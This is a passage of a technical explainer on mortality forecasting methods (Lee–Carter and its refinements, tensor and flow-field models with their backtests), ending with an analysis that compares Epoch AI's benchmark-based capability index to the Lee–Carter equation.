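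How soon this matters depends on the loadings. Girosi and King forecast mortality to 2060 from data ending in 2000. In their forecast for men in New Zealand, 20-year-olds eventually die at a higher rate than 40-year-olds. For men in Hungary, the age profile gets smoother until about 2040, then rougher. Forecasts for single causes of death can go wrong sooner. Cervical cancer becomes more common with age, but the forecast for the United Kingdom lost that pattern.

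A forecast of total life expectancy can remain plausible while this happens, because errors at different ages offset each other. The distortion is more serious for users who need separate figures by age. A health agency that divided its budget according to such a forecast would exaggerate the differences in need between age groups.

### The forecast starts from the wrong death rates

Lee–Carter forecasts originally started from the model's fitted death rates for the last year of data, which differ from the observed rates. Demographers call that year the jump-off year and the resulting error jump-off bias.

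Lee and Miller measured this bias in forecasts for 1990–1997 based on data from 1900–1989. According to Booth and colleagues, the mismatch was already 0.6 years of life expectancy in 1989 and was the main source of error in the forecasts. The forecast gain in life expectancy over those years was close to the actual gain, so the trend was about right but started from the wrong level.

Forecasters can fix this by replacing each age's average log rate, a(x), with its last observed log rate and setting the index to zero in that year. The forecast then starts from the last observed rates. For the original model, Booth and colleagues found that this change alone cut the average absolute error in log death rates from 0.384 to 0.184. The average absolute error in life expectancy fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 years.

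They also tried all 24 combinations of three fitting periods, four ways of adjusting the index and two choices of starting rates. The table gives the average absolute errors for forecasts made with the unadjusted index.

| Record starts | Log death rates, fitted start | Log death rates, observed start | Life expectancy, fitted start (years) | Life expectancy, observed start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
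| 1900 or 1921 | 0.236 | 0.177 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| 1950 | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 1962–1976 | 0.154 | 0.166 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Starting the forecast from observed death rates, rather than fitted ones, helps most when the record is long. A single component with fixed loadings can't match the age patterns of both 1900 and 1985, so it fits the end of the record badly. With a short record, the fit is already close, and switching to observed rates makes forecasts of log death rates slightly worse.

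Starting from observed rates also lets unusual events in a single year distort the forecast. If a harsh winter killed many elderly people in the jump-off year, the forecast starts with death rates that are too high at those ages and never corrects them. Lee and Carter gave this as a reason for caution when they first discussed this approach. *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data* measured the tradeoff in eight European countries. The researchers fitted the model to ten periods, all starting in 1960 and ending in successive years from 2005 to 2014, and forecast life expectancy at age 65 from six sets of starting rates.

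To measure robustness, they recorded how much the forecast for 2020 changed each time they added a year of data, and calculated the standard deviation of these changes. A smaller standard deviation means a more stable forecast. All figures in the table are in years of life, averaged over the eight countries.

| Starting rates | Average error, 1 year ahead | Average error, 5 years ahead | Variability of the 2020 forecast |
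|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Last observed | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average of last 2 years | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average of last 3 years | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Average of last 4 years | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Average of last 5 years | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The last observed rates gave the most accurate forecasts on average, and an average of the last two years was almost as accurate and much more stable. Stability matters because some countries tie the retirement age to forecast life expectancy, and one more year of data should not change that age much. Results varied by country. In the United Kingdom, observed rates cut the one-year error from 0.56 to 0.13 years but made the 2020 forecast slightly less stable. In Belgium, fitted rates gave the most accurate one-year forecast.

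Starting from observed rates improves a forecast most in its first years. Booth and colleagues explain that jump-off bias shrinks over time, while an error in the trend accumulates and soon makes up most of the total error.

### The first year of the record changes the trend

The starting year matters little to the forecast when the index has followed a straight line, as it roughly had in Lee and Carter's US data. But Booth, Maindonald and Smith found that Australia's index did not follow a straight line from 1907 to 1999, so the choice of starting year changed the forecast.

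In the table from Booth and colleagues, shorter records gave better forecasts. Even with observed starting rates, the average error in life expectancy fell from 0.83 years with the longest record to 0.48 with the shortest. A random walk with drift has a constant average slope, so fitting it to a long record projects the average speed of improvement over the whole century, while fitting it to a short record projects the recent speed. The loadings from a short record also reflect the ages that have been improving lately, which reduces the error from keeping loadings fixed.

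How the forecaster adjusts the index also changes the slope. With the longest record, the unadjusted index fell more slowly than the adjusted one in all ten countries. The unadjusted index, combined with fitted starting rates, produced the largest error in the table, 1.81 years. Matching the index to total deaths reduced that error to 0.78 years but increased the error in log death rates from 0.236 to 0.384, so which version is better depends on the measure.

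A shorter record makes the estimated drift less certain. Some of the shortest records in the test ran only from 1976 to 1985, which gives nine yearly steps. Uncertainty about the drift multiplies the width of the forecast interval by √(1 + h/n), where h is the number of years forecast and n is the number of yearly steps in the record. For a 15-year forecast, this factor is 1.63 with nine steps and 1.08 with the 85 steps from 1900 to 1985. For a 50-year forecast, it is 2.6 with nine steps and 1.3 with 85.

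The test covered only 15 years, and Booth and colleagues warn that the ranking of fitting periods could differ at longer horizons. Their evidence supports short fitting periods for forecasts of about 15 years, but it doesn't show that ten or twenty years of data are enough for a pension forecast 75 years ahead. A statistical rule for choosing the starting year, like the one in the Booth–Maindonald–Smith version, makes the choice repeatable, though the forecaster still has to choose the rule.

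### Intervals are too narrow for some quantities and too wide for others

The Social Security working paper also reports what share of later values fell inside the model's 90% forecast intervals. For death rates at all ages together, the share was below 80% in nine of the 16 countries and reached 90% in only four.

The intervals failed mainly at old ages. They contained fewer than 80% of the actual rates for ages 65 and over in 14 countries, but more than 90% for ages 0 to 19 in 12 countries. Death rates at old ages fell slowly for most of the past century, so the model gives those ages small loadings and therefore narrow intervals. When those rates later began to fall faster, they soon moved outside the intervals.

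The intervals for life expectancy were too wide. In most countries they contained every later value, even at horizons of 16 years or more. In Japan, the intervals for death rates were too narrow and contained only 36% of the actual rates, but the intervals for all 276 life expectancy forecasts contained the actual value. In the model, a shock to the index moves death rates at every age in the same direction, so the simulated paths for life expectancy spread far apart. The actual errors at different ages partly canceled out, so life expectancy stayed well inside its intervals.

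In Lee and Miller's US test, the intervals for life expectancy were too wide at horizons of up to 50 years and too narrow beyond that. The result for longer horizons rests on little evidence, because a US record that ends in 1998 contains few separate periods of more than 50 years.

Pension planners need to know how many retired people there will be for each person of working age. The working paper's version of this ratio uses only the forecast death rates and leaves out births and migration. At horizons of 16 years or more, the Lee–Carter intervals for the ratio contained none of the later values in five countries. With people under 20 added to the retired, the intervals contained none in eight countries. A planner could not have seen this problem from the wide intervals for life expectancy alone.

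The rival model in the working paper estimates the shocks at each age from the data and allows any correlation between them. Its intervals for death rates contained more of the actual values in every country. For both pension ratios, they contained more than 90% in every country except Austria and Germany, where they did badly. The intervals were also much wider, ranging from less than 1.5 times as wide in the United States to nearly 10 times in Finland. The working paper favors this model as the cautious choice for pension planning, although its central forecasts were no more accurate overall.

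### Letting the loadings change

Starting from observed rates and fitting to a shorter record both leave the loadings fixed, so the gaps between ages still grow in a straight line. To prevent this, the forecaster has to let the loadings change during the forecast.

Li, Lee and Gerland proposed a method that does this in stages. The forecaster first runs the ordinary Lee–Carter model to get a path for life expectancy. *Lifespan Disparity as an Additional Indicator for Evaluating Mortality Forecasts* explains that once forecast life expectancy passes 80, the loadings start to move from their present values toward a final set, which they reach when life expectancy is 102. In the final set, the rate of improvement is the same at all ages from 0 to 64 and gradually declines with age after that. Large improvements therefore move from younger to older ages as the forecast proceeds.

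This makes the age pattern more plausible but doesn't correct life expectancy, which still comes from the original model. In the two-age example, this rotation would move some of the improvement from birth to age 70 but keep life expectancy at 83.46, when the actual figure was 84.75. The method also adds assumptions that the forecaster can't estimate from past data, since no country has a life expectancy near 102.

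Chen and colleagues object that the final set of loadings depends on expert judgment, and they estimate changing loadings from the data instead. They repeat the singular value decomposition for each year in the record, with more weight on nearby years, to get that year's loadings. They then forecast the loadings along with the index. In their tests on 15 countries, this consistently gave more accurate forecasts than the standard model. *Forecasting Inequalities in Survival to Retirement Age by Socioeconomic Status* likewise reports that models with changing rates of improvement tend to forecast both life expectancy and the variation in lifespans more accurately.

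Chen and colleagues also prove that the gaps between ages will grow without limit unless all ages end up with the same loading. Far into the future, the gap between two log death rates grows each year by the difference between their long-run rates of improvement, so it stays bounded only if that difference is zero. With 101 single ages and loadings that sum to 1, each loading must approach 1/101.

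With 101 ages, the method needs about 300 more parameters than the original model, and the forecaster has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance in time. The researchers also imposed the assumption that loadings are equal in the long run. Before they added it, their estimates showed improvement slowing at the very oldest ages, which would have widened the gap between old and young.

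## Mortality models with several components and many countries

Chen and colleagues' main model lets loadings change over time, but each forecast still relies on one index and one country's record. Other demographers have added components, so that the age pattern can change in more than one way, or have used other countries' experience to keep forecasts from drifting. Clark's 2026 flow-field model does both. In a test with horizons of up to 50 years, its life expectancy forecasts were a third as biased as Lee–Carter's, but their average error was slightly larger.

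### Adding components

In *Robust forecasting of mortality and fertility rates* (2005), Hyndman and Ullah replaced the single product in the Lee–Carter equation with a sum:

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b₁(x)k₁(t) + b₂(x)k₂(t) + … + error

They first smooth each year's log death rates across ages, which removes much of the chance variation between neighboring ages. They then extract several components and extend each index with its own time series model. With one index, a fall in child mortality always comes with a proportional change at every other age, but two or more allow a forecast in which child mortality falls while deaths among young adults hold steady.

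The extra components help more with death rates than with life expectancy. Shang, Booth and Hyndman (2011), in *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy*, compared ten methods on 14 countries, using one-year-ahead forecasts over the 30 years to 2004. For men, a version of Hyndman–Ullah that gives recent years more weight had an average error of 0.106 in log death rates, against 0.326 for the original Lee–Carter. But Lee–Miller, which has only one component, forecast men's life expectancy best, with an average error of 0.24 years against 0.35 for the weighted Hyndman–Ullah.

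All ten methods overestimated death rates at older ages. Additional components describe past age patterns more fully, but the forecaster still extends each one from its own past values, so the forecast misses a later acceleration in the decline of death rates at old ages.

### Sharing a trend among countries

If forecasters extend each country's trend separately, small differences in drift eventually produce large differences in mortality, even between similar neighbors. Li and Lee prevented this by giving a group of countries a common index:

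log m(c,x,t) = a(c,x) + B(x)K(t) + b(c,x)k(c,t) + error

Here c is the country, K(t) is the index for the whole group, and k(c,t) is the country's departure from it. The common index follows a random walk with drift. Each year's departure is a fraction of the previous year's plus a new shock. If the fraction is 0.9, half of a departure disappears in about 6.6 years. Countries can therefore differ for a while, but in the long run the ratio between their death rates at a given age settles at a constant, as *Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries* explains.

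Chen and colleagues applied this model to 15 countries. They averaged the log death rates across the countries, fitted an ordinary Lee–Carter model to the averages, and then applied singular value decomposition to what remained in each country. The method stops death rates from diverging between countries, but they can still diverge between ages because the common loadings B(x) are fixed.

### Making the gain depend on the level

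Raftery, Chunn and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries*, forecast life expectancy directly and let the expected gain depend on its current level. They built on a curve that United Nations analysts already used. If L is life expectancy, the expected gain over the next five years is

g(L) = p / (1 + exp[−r(L − m)]) − (p − z) / (1 + exp[−s(L − n)])

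The first term grows as hygiene, nutrition and immunization spread. The second takes effect once countries have made the easiest gains and further progress depends on heart disease, cancer and other causes of death at older ages. At very high levels the gain settles at z. In the UN's medium-pace curve for men, p is 2.93, z is 0.40, m is 36.3, n is 66.9, r is 0.107 and s is 0.222, which gives these gains:

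| Men's life expectancy now | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the next five years | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

If a country's life expectancy starts at 60 and keeps rising by 2.27 years every five years, it reaches 82.7 after 50 years. If its gains follow the curve instead, it reaches 74.3.

Raftery and colleagues estimated a separate curve for each of 158 countries. They assumed that the countries' parameters came from common distributions, so the estimates for a country with an erratic record also draw on data from the others. They added random shocks, which are larger where life expectancy is low. They capped the long-run gain z at 1.15 years per five-year period, based on how fast the world's highest male life expectancy has risen.

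To test the model, they fitted it to data from 1950–1995 and made 316 forecasts for the next ten years. The average error was 1.07 years, compared with 1.86 for the UN's procedure at the time, and the 80% intervals contained 82% of the outcomes. The UN has since adopted the method for its official projections. The test covered only men and only ten years, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of projections to 2100. The method also produces a single number for each country and year, so forecasters need another model to turn it into death rates by age.

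### Splitting a four-way table

The models above use a table of ages and years, or life expectancy alone. The Tucker decomposition extends singular value decomposition to tensors. *Extending the Lee–Carter model* (Russolillo, Giordano and Haberman, 2011) applies it to a three-way table of years, age groups and populations. In 2020, Dong and colleagues published another tensor method for several populations.

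*Multi-dimensional Mortality* (Clark, 2026) adds sex as a fourth dimension. Each entry is the logit of the probability of dying within the year at a given age. That probability is close to the death rate except at very old ages. The version of the tensor used for the flow-field model has 2 sexes, 110 ages, 48 countries and 274 years, or about 2.9 million cells. Sweden's record begins in 1751, but most other countries' records start much later, so many cells have no data. Clark fills each gap with that country's average over time.

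The decomposition has two kinds of parts. Each dimension has a factor matrix, whose columns are patterns along that dimension. The age matrix, for example, has 110 rows and 42 columns. Its first column follows the average rise and fall of mortality with age, and its second contrasts childhood with adulthood. The other part is the core, a smaller tensor whose entries measure how strongly each combination of a sex pattern, an age pattern, a country pattern and a year pattern contributes. The formula for rebuilding one cell is

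M(s,a,c,t) ≈ Σ G(i,j,k,l) · S(s,i) · A(a,j) · C(c,k) · T(t,l)

where S, A, C and T are the factor matrices for sex, age, country and year, G is the core, and the sum runs over every combination of patterns. In an ordinary two-way table with one component, this reduces to a loading times an index value, scaled by a single number in the core.

To find the factor matrices, Clark flattens the tensor into a two-dimensional table, once for each dimension. The table for age has 110 rows and a column for every combination of sex, country and year. Singular value decomposition of this table gives the age patterns, and the same operation on the other three tables gives the sex, country and year patterns. Multiplying the tensor by the transposed factor matrices gives the core. With 2 sex patterns, 42 age patterns, 46 country patterns and 100 year patterns, the core has 386,400 entries. The core and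 the factor matrices together hold about a seventh as many numbers as the tensor.

For a given country and year, the forecaster multiplies the core by that country's row and that year's row, which leaves a 2-by-42 grid of 84 numbers. Multiplying this grid by the sex and age matrices rebuilds the 220 probabilities of dying, one for each sex at each age.

Clark first forecast these grids with a more conventional time series method, in which each country's drift was 80% the average for all countries and 20% its own. Clark reports that in tests up to 15 years ahead, the average error in life expectancy was 1.44 years, the same as for Hyndman–Ullah and 17% lower than for Lee–Carter. The improvement was larger for the difference between men's and women's life expectancy, where the average error was 0.60 years, compared with 0.84 for Hyndman–Ullah and 1.11 for Lee–Carter.

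### Replacing the calendar with the level of mortality

The flow-field model starts from the same grids. Principal component analysis of the 84 numbers, across all countries and years, gives five components that together explain 97.1% of the variance. The first explains 91.8% and follows the general level of mortality. The next four explain 2.6%, 1.5%, 0.7% and 0.4%, and describe differences by age and sex.

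Lee–Carter would extend the first component along its trend in time. The flow-field model instead looks up how fast countries have usually moved when they were at that level. If s₁(h) is the level h years into the forecast, where lower values mean lower mortality, then

s₁(h) = s₁(h−1) + g[s₁(h−1)]

The speed function g replaces the drift. Clark estimates it by smoothing each country's path to remove the effects of wars and epidemics, calculating the yearly changes, and fitting a smooth curve of change against level across all the countries. The forecast can also use a country's own recent speed, but the best setting in the tests did not use it.

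Countries at the same level have changed at different speeds in different eras, so recent data count more. An observation 12 years before the forecast begins has half the weight of a current one, an observation 24 years before has a quarter, and anything older than 40 years has none.

The other four components follow the level. For each one, a second smooth curve f gives its typical value at every level of mortality, and the forecast moves from the country's present value toward the typical one:

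s_k(h) = α^h · s_k(0) + (1 − α^h) · f_k[s₁(h)]

The constant α differs by component, and the half-lives range from 12 to 32 years. Russia's unusually high mortality among working-age men, for example, fades over decades. Because the forecast keeps mixing in the starting value, even a country that already has a typical age pattern falls behind the typical path as its level improves. The second component, with a half-life of 32 years, makes only about a fifth of the typical change in the first ten years.

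The model makes two further adjustments, one at the start of the path and one at the end. Five components don't reproduce a country's latest death rates exactly, so the model adds the difference back at the start and halves it every two years. Because no data exist for mortality lower than any country has reached, the model gradually replaces its curves, from a life expectancy of about 78, with straight lines that continue their slope at that point. Clark compared the direction of these lines with the last 20 years in Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Spain and Italy. They agreed closely, but the model's movement was about 40% slower.

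According to Clark, the mortality transition is essentially one-dimensional, so that knowing the level of mortality is almost enough to know everything else. Yearly changes in the first two components strongly support this, with a correlation of −0.92. The other three components give weaker support. Their correlations with the first are only about 0.5 to 0.6 in size, so changes in the level account for between a quarter and a third of their variation. The calculation also includes war and epidemic years. A war raises the level of mortality and distorts its age pattern at the same time, so part of the correlation may come from such shocks rather than from long-term progress.

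### The 50-year test

Clark tested the model on one country at a time, leaving that country out when fitting the speed function and the typical paths. Forecasts started ten years apart and ran for up to 50 years, which gave 9,507 forecasts to compare with actual life expectancy. The comparison forecasts, for the same countries and years, came from Lee–Carter, Hyndman–Ullah and Clark's own reimplementation of the Raftery model. Errors in the table are in years of life.

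| Method | Average error | Bias | Average error, years 1–5 | Average error, years 26–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow field | 4.100 | +1.058 | 2.984 | 5.010 |
| Lee–Carter | 3.818 | −3.205 | 1.471 | 6.014 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 4.094 | −3.534 | 1.092 | 6.791 |
| Raftery, reimplemented | 4.764 | +3.307 | 1.095 | 7.125 |

Clark emphasizes the bias, arguing that a pension system can absorb random errors but not forecasts that are always too low. The flow field clearly does best on bias. It also has the lowest error beyond 25 years, 17% below Lee–Carter's.

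Lee–Carter still has the lowest average error overall. Its lead is wider when the errors are squared before averaging, because the flow field made more very large errors. The flow field's small bias therefore comes partly from large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

Its death rate forecasts support the same conclusion. On average they were too high in every age group, which would normally make life expectancy forecasts too low, yet those were also too high. This can happen if the model's death rates were too low when mortality was high and too high when mortality was low, because the same percentage error in death rates changes life expectancy by more years when mortality is high.

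The flow field does badly in the first five years, with an average error of almost three years of life expectancy. Men's life expectancy in the leading countries has taken more than a decade to rise that much. Clark attributes the error to the model ignoring each country's recent momentum, but changing the weight given to momentum altered the average error by only a few hundredths of a year. An error this large so early suggests that the forecasts start from the wrong level.

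Clark says the flow field overtakes Lee–Carter near year 12, but the averages suggest a later date. Because of how the forecasts were spaced, only about one in six of the 9,507 comparisons falls in the first five years. Lee–Carter's lead of 1.5 years in that period therefore accounts for about 0.25 years of its overall lead of 0.28 years. The rest must come from later years, and since Lee–Carter was behind after year 25, it must have been clearly ahead, on average, between years 6 and 25.

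### Whether the forecasts used later data

A Lee–Carter forecast made in 1970 uses only one country's data up to 1970. For a fair comparison, the flow field should also use no data from after 1970, even from other countries. Clark's descriptions of the test conflict on whether it does. Clark writes in one place that the flow field is built from the other 47 countries "using all available years", but the step-by-step algorithm uses only data up to the year the forecast begins.

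If the first description is right, a forecast for Poland from 1970 could draw on what happened in Sweden and Japan over the following decades. The test may have included forecasts that used later data in this way. Sweden's record begins in 1751 and the next, France's, begins in 1816, so a flow field for Sweden in 1780 that used only other countries' earlier data would have no data. The test either left such forecasts out or used later years.

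Even under the stricter description, the forecasts used some later information. Clark calculated the Tucker decomposition and the five components once, from all countries and years, including the country under test. The 12-year half-life came from a search that included every country. The straight-line extension starts at a life expectancy of 78, which no country had reached in 1970. These choices probably matter less than the speed function would, but they mean that nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.

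Later data would mainly reduce bias. In many countries mortality fell slowly for much of the nineteenth century and then much faster. A model fitted only to the early record would extend the slow decline and predict life expectancies that were too low. Fitting the model to later decades from other countries as well would prevent this error. A stricter test would re-estimate everything, including the decomposition, using only data that existed when each forecast began.

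### Why the Lee–Carter forecasts were too low

Clark attributes the negative bias of Lee–Carter and Hyndman–Ullah to a slowdown in the decline of mortality. In this account, both methods extrapolate the past rate of decline, so their forecasts become too pessimistic about survival when the decline slows.

A slowdown in mortality decline would bias life expectancy forecasts upward, but Lee–Carter's bias was −3.2 years. Suppose a country's mortality index has been falling by 1 a year, and the decline then slows to 0.5 a year. After 50 years, the forecast index is 25 points too low, so forecast death rates are too low and forecast life expectancy is too high. Clark's warning that a steady trend carries the index far below any level yet observed has the same problem, because an index that falls too far also makes forecast life expectancy too high.

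A more likely cause is that mortality fell faster than before in some periods and improvement moved from children to old people, as in the earlier backtests.

Part of the bias also comes from the version of Lee–Carter that Clark chose, which doesn't adjust the index and starts from fitted death rates. In the test by Booth and colleagues, this combination had the largest life expectancy error when the record was long. Shang and colleagues found the unadjusted method the worst of their ten for life expectancy. Even one year ahead, its forecasts were too low by an average of 1.0 years for men and 1.5 for women. Lee–Miller, which starts from observed rates, had an average error of about 0.24 years for both sexes. Clark's comparison therefore overstates how much bias a forecaster would remove by switching from a good version of Lee–Carter to the flow field.

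The comparison also does not show that making gains depend on the current level of life expectancy reduces bias. The reimplemented Raftery model does this too, and its bias was +3.3 years, about as large as Lee–Carter's but in the opposite direction. Clark attributes this to the part of the model that derives men's life expectancy from women's.

Any forecaster could also subtract a known bias. Clark corrects the flow field's published intervals this way, subtracting the average test error at each horizon. The 95% intervals then contain 94.9% of outcomes, but Clark set their width from the same errors, so this is not an independent check. The 80% intervals contain 89%, so they are too wide.

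### Death rates by age and the countries at the frontier

The flow field also has the advantage of forecasting all ages and both sexes together. Clark compared the flow field's death rates with those of the reimplemented Raftery model in 1.66 million cases, weighting each age by the share of people who survive to it. The average error in log death rates was 0.424 for the flow field and 1.143 for the Raftery model.

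The competing method was weak: even in the first five years its average error was 1.29, which corresponds to death rates wrong by a factor of about 3.6. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, none of the ten methods had an average error above 0.43 one year ahead. Clark left Lee–Carter and Hyndman–Ullah out of this comparison, although both forecast death rates at every age.

The shared sex and age matrices do not rule out implausible results, such as forecasts in which women die at higher rates than men, though Clark maintains that they do. The logit keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but the sex matrix has two independent patterns for two sexes, so it can reproduce any pair of numbers, including a pair in the wrong order. The forecasts stay plausible because the five components stay close to paths that real countries have followed. In the 50-year forecasts that Clark plotted, women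 never die at higher rates than men.

That protection weakens for populations unlike those in the database, most of which are European. In South Africa, for example, life expectancy rose quickly as HIV treatment spread, and the other countries' records contain little that resembles this. The protection also weakens for the countries with the lowest mortality. A country with a life expectancy of 70 can follow a path that others have already taken, but Japan has no such path to follow. Its forecast depends on the straight-line extension, which assumes that a slope measured at a life expectancy of 78 will hold at 90.

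## Turning benchmark scores into one capability index

Ho and colleagues could not use ordinary singular value decomposition on their mostly empty table, so they wrote an equation for a single score and searched for the numbers that best reproduced the scores they had. Each AI model m has a capability C(m), and each benchmark b has a difficulty D(b) and a slope α(b). The predicted score is

score(m,b) = σ(α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)])

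where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. It reverses the logit, turning any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

The slope controls how fast the score rises around that point. It is steep if all the tasks are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

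| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but it is useful over a narrower range of capability.

The equation resembles those of item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who took different exams. That theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark because many benchmarks have no published results for each question.

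### How overlapping tests link models

The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them through shared benchmarks. In this invented example, only the middle model has scores on both benchmarks.

| | Old model | Middle model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 27% | 88% | |
| Hard benchmark | | 12% | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. The old model's 27% and the middle model's 88% on that benchmark have logits of about −1 and 2, so those are the two models' capabilities. The middle model's 12% on the hard benchmark has a logit of about −2, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 4. The new model's 73% on the hard benchmark has a logit of about 1, so its capability is 5, which is 6 units above the old model's. Neither benchmark could have measured this gap well on its own, because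 the equation predicts that the new model would score 99.3% on the easy one and the old model 0.7% on the hard one.

In practice the slopes are also unknown, and one shared model is not enough to find them. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, the same four scores would imply a difficulty of 3 for that benchmark and a capability of 3.5 for the new model, and the gap would shrink from 6 to 4.5. A second model with scores on both benchmarks would make it possible to find the slope, because a slope of 2 would make the difference between the two models' logits twice as large on the hard benchmark as on the easy one.

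This is why Ho and colleagues dropped models with three scores or fewer. When they relaxed the rule, most capability estimates hardly changed, but more models had implausibly high or low estimates.

### Fitting the numbers

The search starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, which takes a few seconds. The fit estimates 253 free numbers from 1,324 scores, about five scores for each number. Lee and Carter had about 11 death rates for each number they estimated.

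Ho and colleagues also added a small penalty that grows with the squares of the estimated numbers. Without it, the capability estimate for a model that got everything right would have no upper limit, because raising the estimate would always bring the predicted scores closer to 100%. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty formula from an earlier version of the index. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, that formula penalizes a capability of 2 about as much as mispredicting one score by 4 percentage points, so it has little effect on a model with several informative scores.

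### The same equation as Lee–Carter

Taking the logit of both sides of the scoring equation gives

logit score(m,b) = −α(b)D(b) + α(b)C(m)

This has the same form as the Lee–Carter equation, in which the log death rate is a(x) + b(x)k(t) plus an error.

| Lee–Carter | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Age x | Benchmark b |
| Year t | AI model m |
| Log death rate | Logit of the score |
| Average a(x) | −α(b)D(b), minus slope times difficulty |
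| Loading b(x) | Slope α(b) |
| Mortality index k(t) | Capability C(m) |

The benchmark equation has the same two ambiguities. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty, because only the difference between them matters. Lee and Carter fixed the scale by making the loadings sum to 1, and the zero point by making the index values sum to 0. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests common-sense reasoning about sentences, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

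GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65, so the logit of its predicted WinoGrande score is 1 × (2.65 − 0) = 2.65, and the predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−2.65)), or 93%. The original GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, has a predicted score of 83%. The difference is only 10 points because both models' capabilities are well above WinoGrande's difficulty.

The term −α(b)D(b) replaces a(x), but it is not the benchmark's average logit. If evaluators ran an easy benchmark only on weak models and a hard one only on strong models, both might average 50%. Subtracting each row's average, as Lee and Carter did, would then erase the difference in difficulty. This problem does not arise in a complete table, where every row covers the same columns.

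Lee and Carter minimized squared errors in log death rates, while Ho and colleagues minimized squared errors in the scores, not in their logits. An error of 0.1 in the logit changes a score by 2.5 percentage points near 50% but by only 0.1 points near 99%. The fit therefore depends mostly on scores in the middle of the range, and it can include scores of 0% and 100% even though their logits are infinite.

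### Capabilities belong to models, not years

Neither method uses time when it estimates its index. If a demographer shuffled the years in a mortality table, singular value decomposition would still give each year the same index value. Each value belongs to a year, so sorting the values by year gives an evenly spaced time series with one value per year.

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability for each model and used release dates only after the fit, when they drew a straight line through the frontier models. These models are unevenly spaced in time, and each has a higher capability than the last by definition, whereas the mortality index can rise or fall. A model is also more likely to count as part of the frontier if the fit overestimated its capability.

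### From capability to the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, where three of the paper's authors worked, publishes the index as a continuously updated version of this model. It moves the capabilities to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. In Ho and colleagues' results these two models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so the conversion would be

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

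One unit of capability is then about 24 ECI points. The capability of OpenAI's o3 changes from 2.51 to 146.7. WinoGrande's difficulty becomes 86.9 and its slope 0.042. GPT-5's predicted score on WinoGrande stays at 93%, because 0.042 × (150 − 86.9) is again 2.65.

The data behind the index have grown. An early version described by Epoch AI used 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives 41 benchmarks, and its *Included benchmarks* gives 59, with published values for 264 models. The index leaves out models released before 2023 because they have too few scores.

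Epoch AI also rescales some scores before the fit, so that guessing counts as zero on multiple-choice tests and the highest achievable score counts as 100% on tests with known faults. For example, it found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, a set of difficult mathematics problems. That made the highest achievable score 57%, so a raw score of 27% becomes 47%.

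The early version of the index gave a model a separate value for each reasoning setting, so GPT-5 had 150.0 at medium and 149.6 at high. The current version gives each model a single value, based on its best result on each benchmark at any setting. This is meant to capture the upper end of a model's ability, but it favors models that evaluators tested at more settings, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

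In its analysis of data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI still measured uncertainty by refitting the index to randomly redrawn sets of scores. It now describes a Bayesian method, which estimates the range of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that could plausibly have produced the scores, and reports each model's average capability with a 90% interval. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. The initial constraints, that the difficulties sum to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1, are now closer to Lee and Carter's.

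The minimum for including a model is also stricter, and now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. A model with four scores of 99% would have met the old minimum, although those scores are little help in estimating how capable it is.

Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering using a step that resembles Lee and Carter's adjustment of the mortality index to match total deaths. It keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed, as Lee and Carter did with the averages and loadings, and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one subject. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160. Epoch AI warns against using these indices to compare long-term progress between subjects, because the method makes every subject's index rise at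 the same overall pace as the general one.

### New data revise old values

Each update refits every model and benchmark together, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. The table compares the early version of the index, whose newest models came out in September 2025, with the version from September 2026. Where the early version had several settings for a model, the table gives the highest value.

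| Model | Early version | September 2026 | 90% interval, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | Fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 140.6 | 144.4 | 142.3–146.2 |
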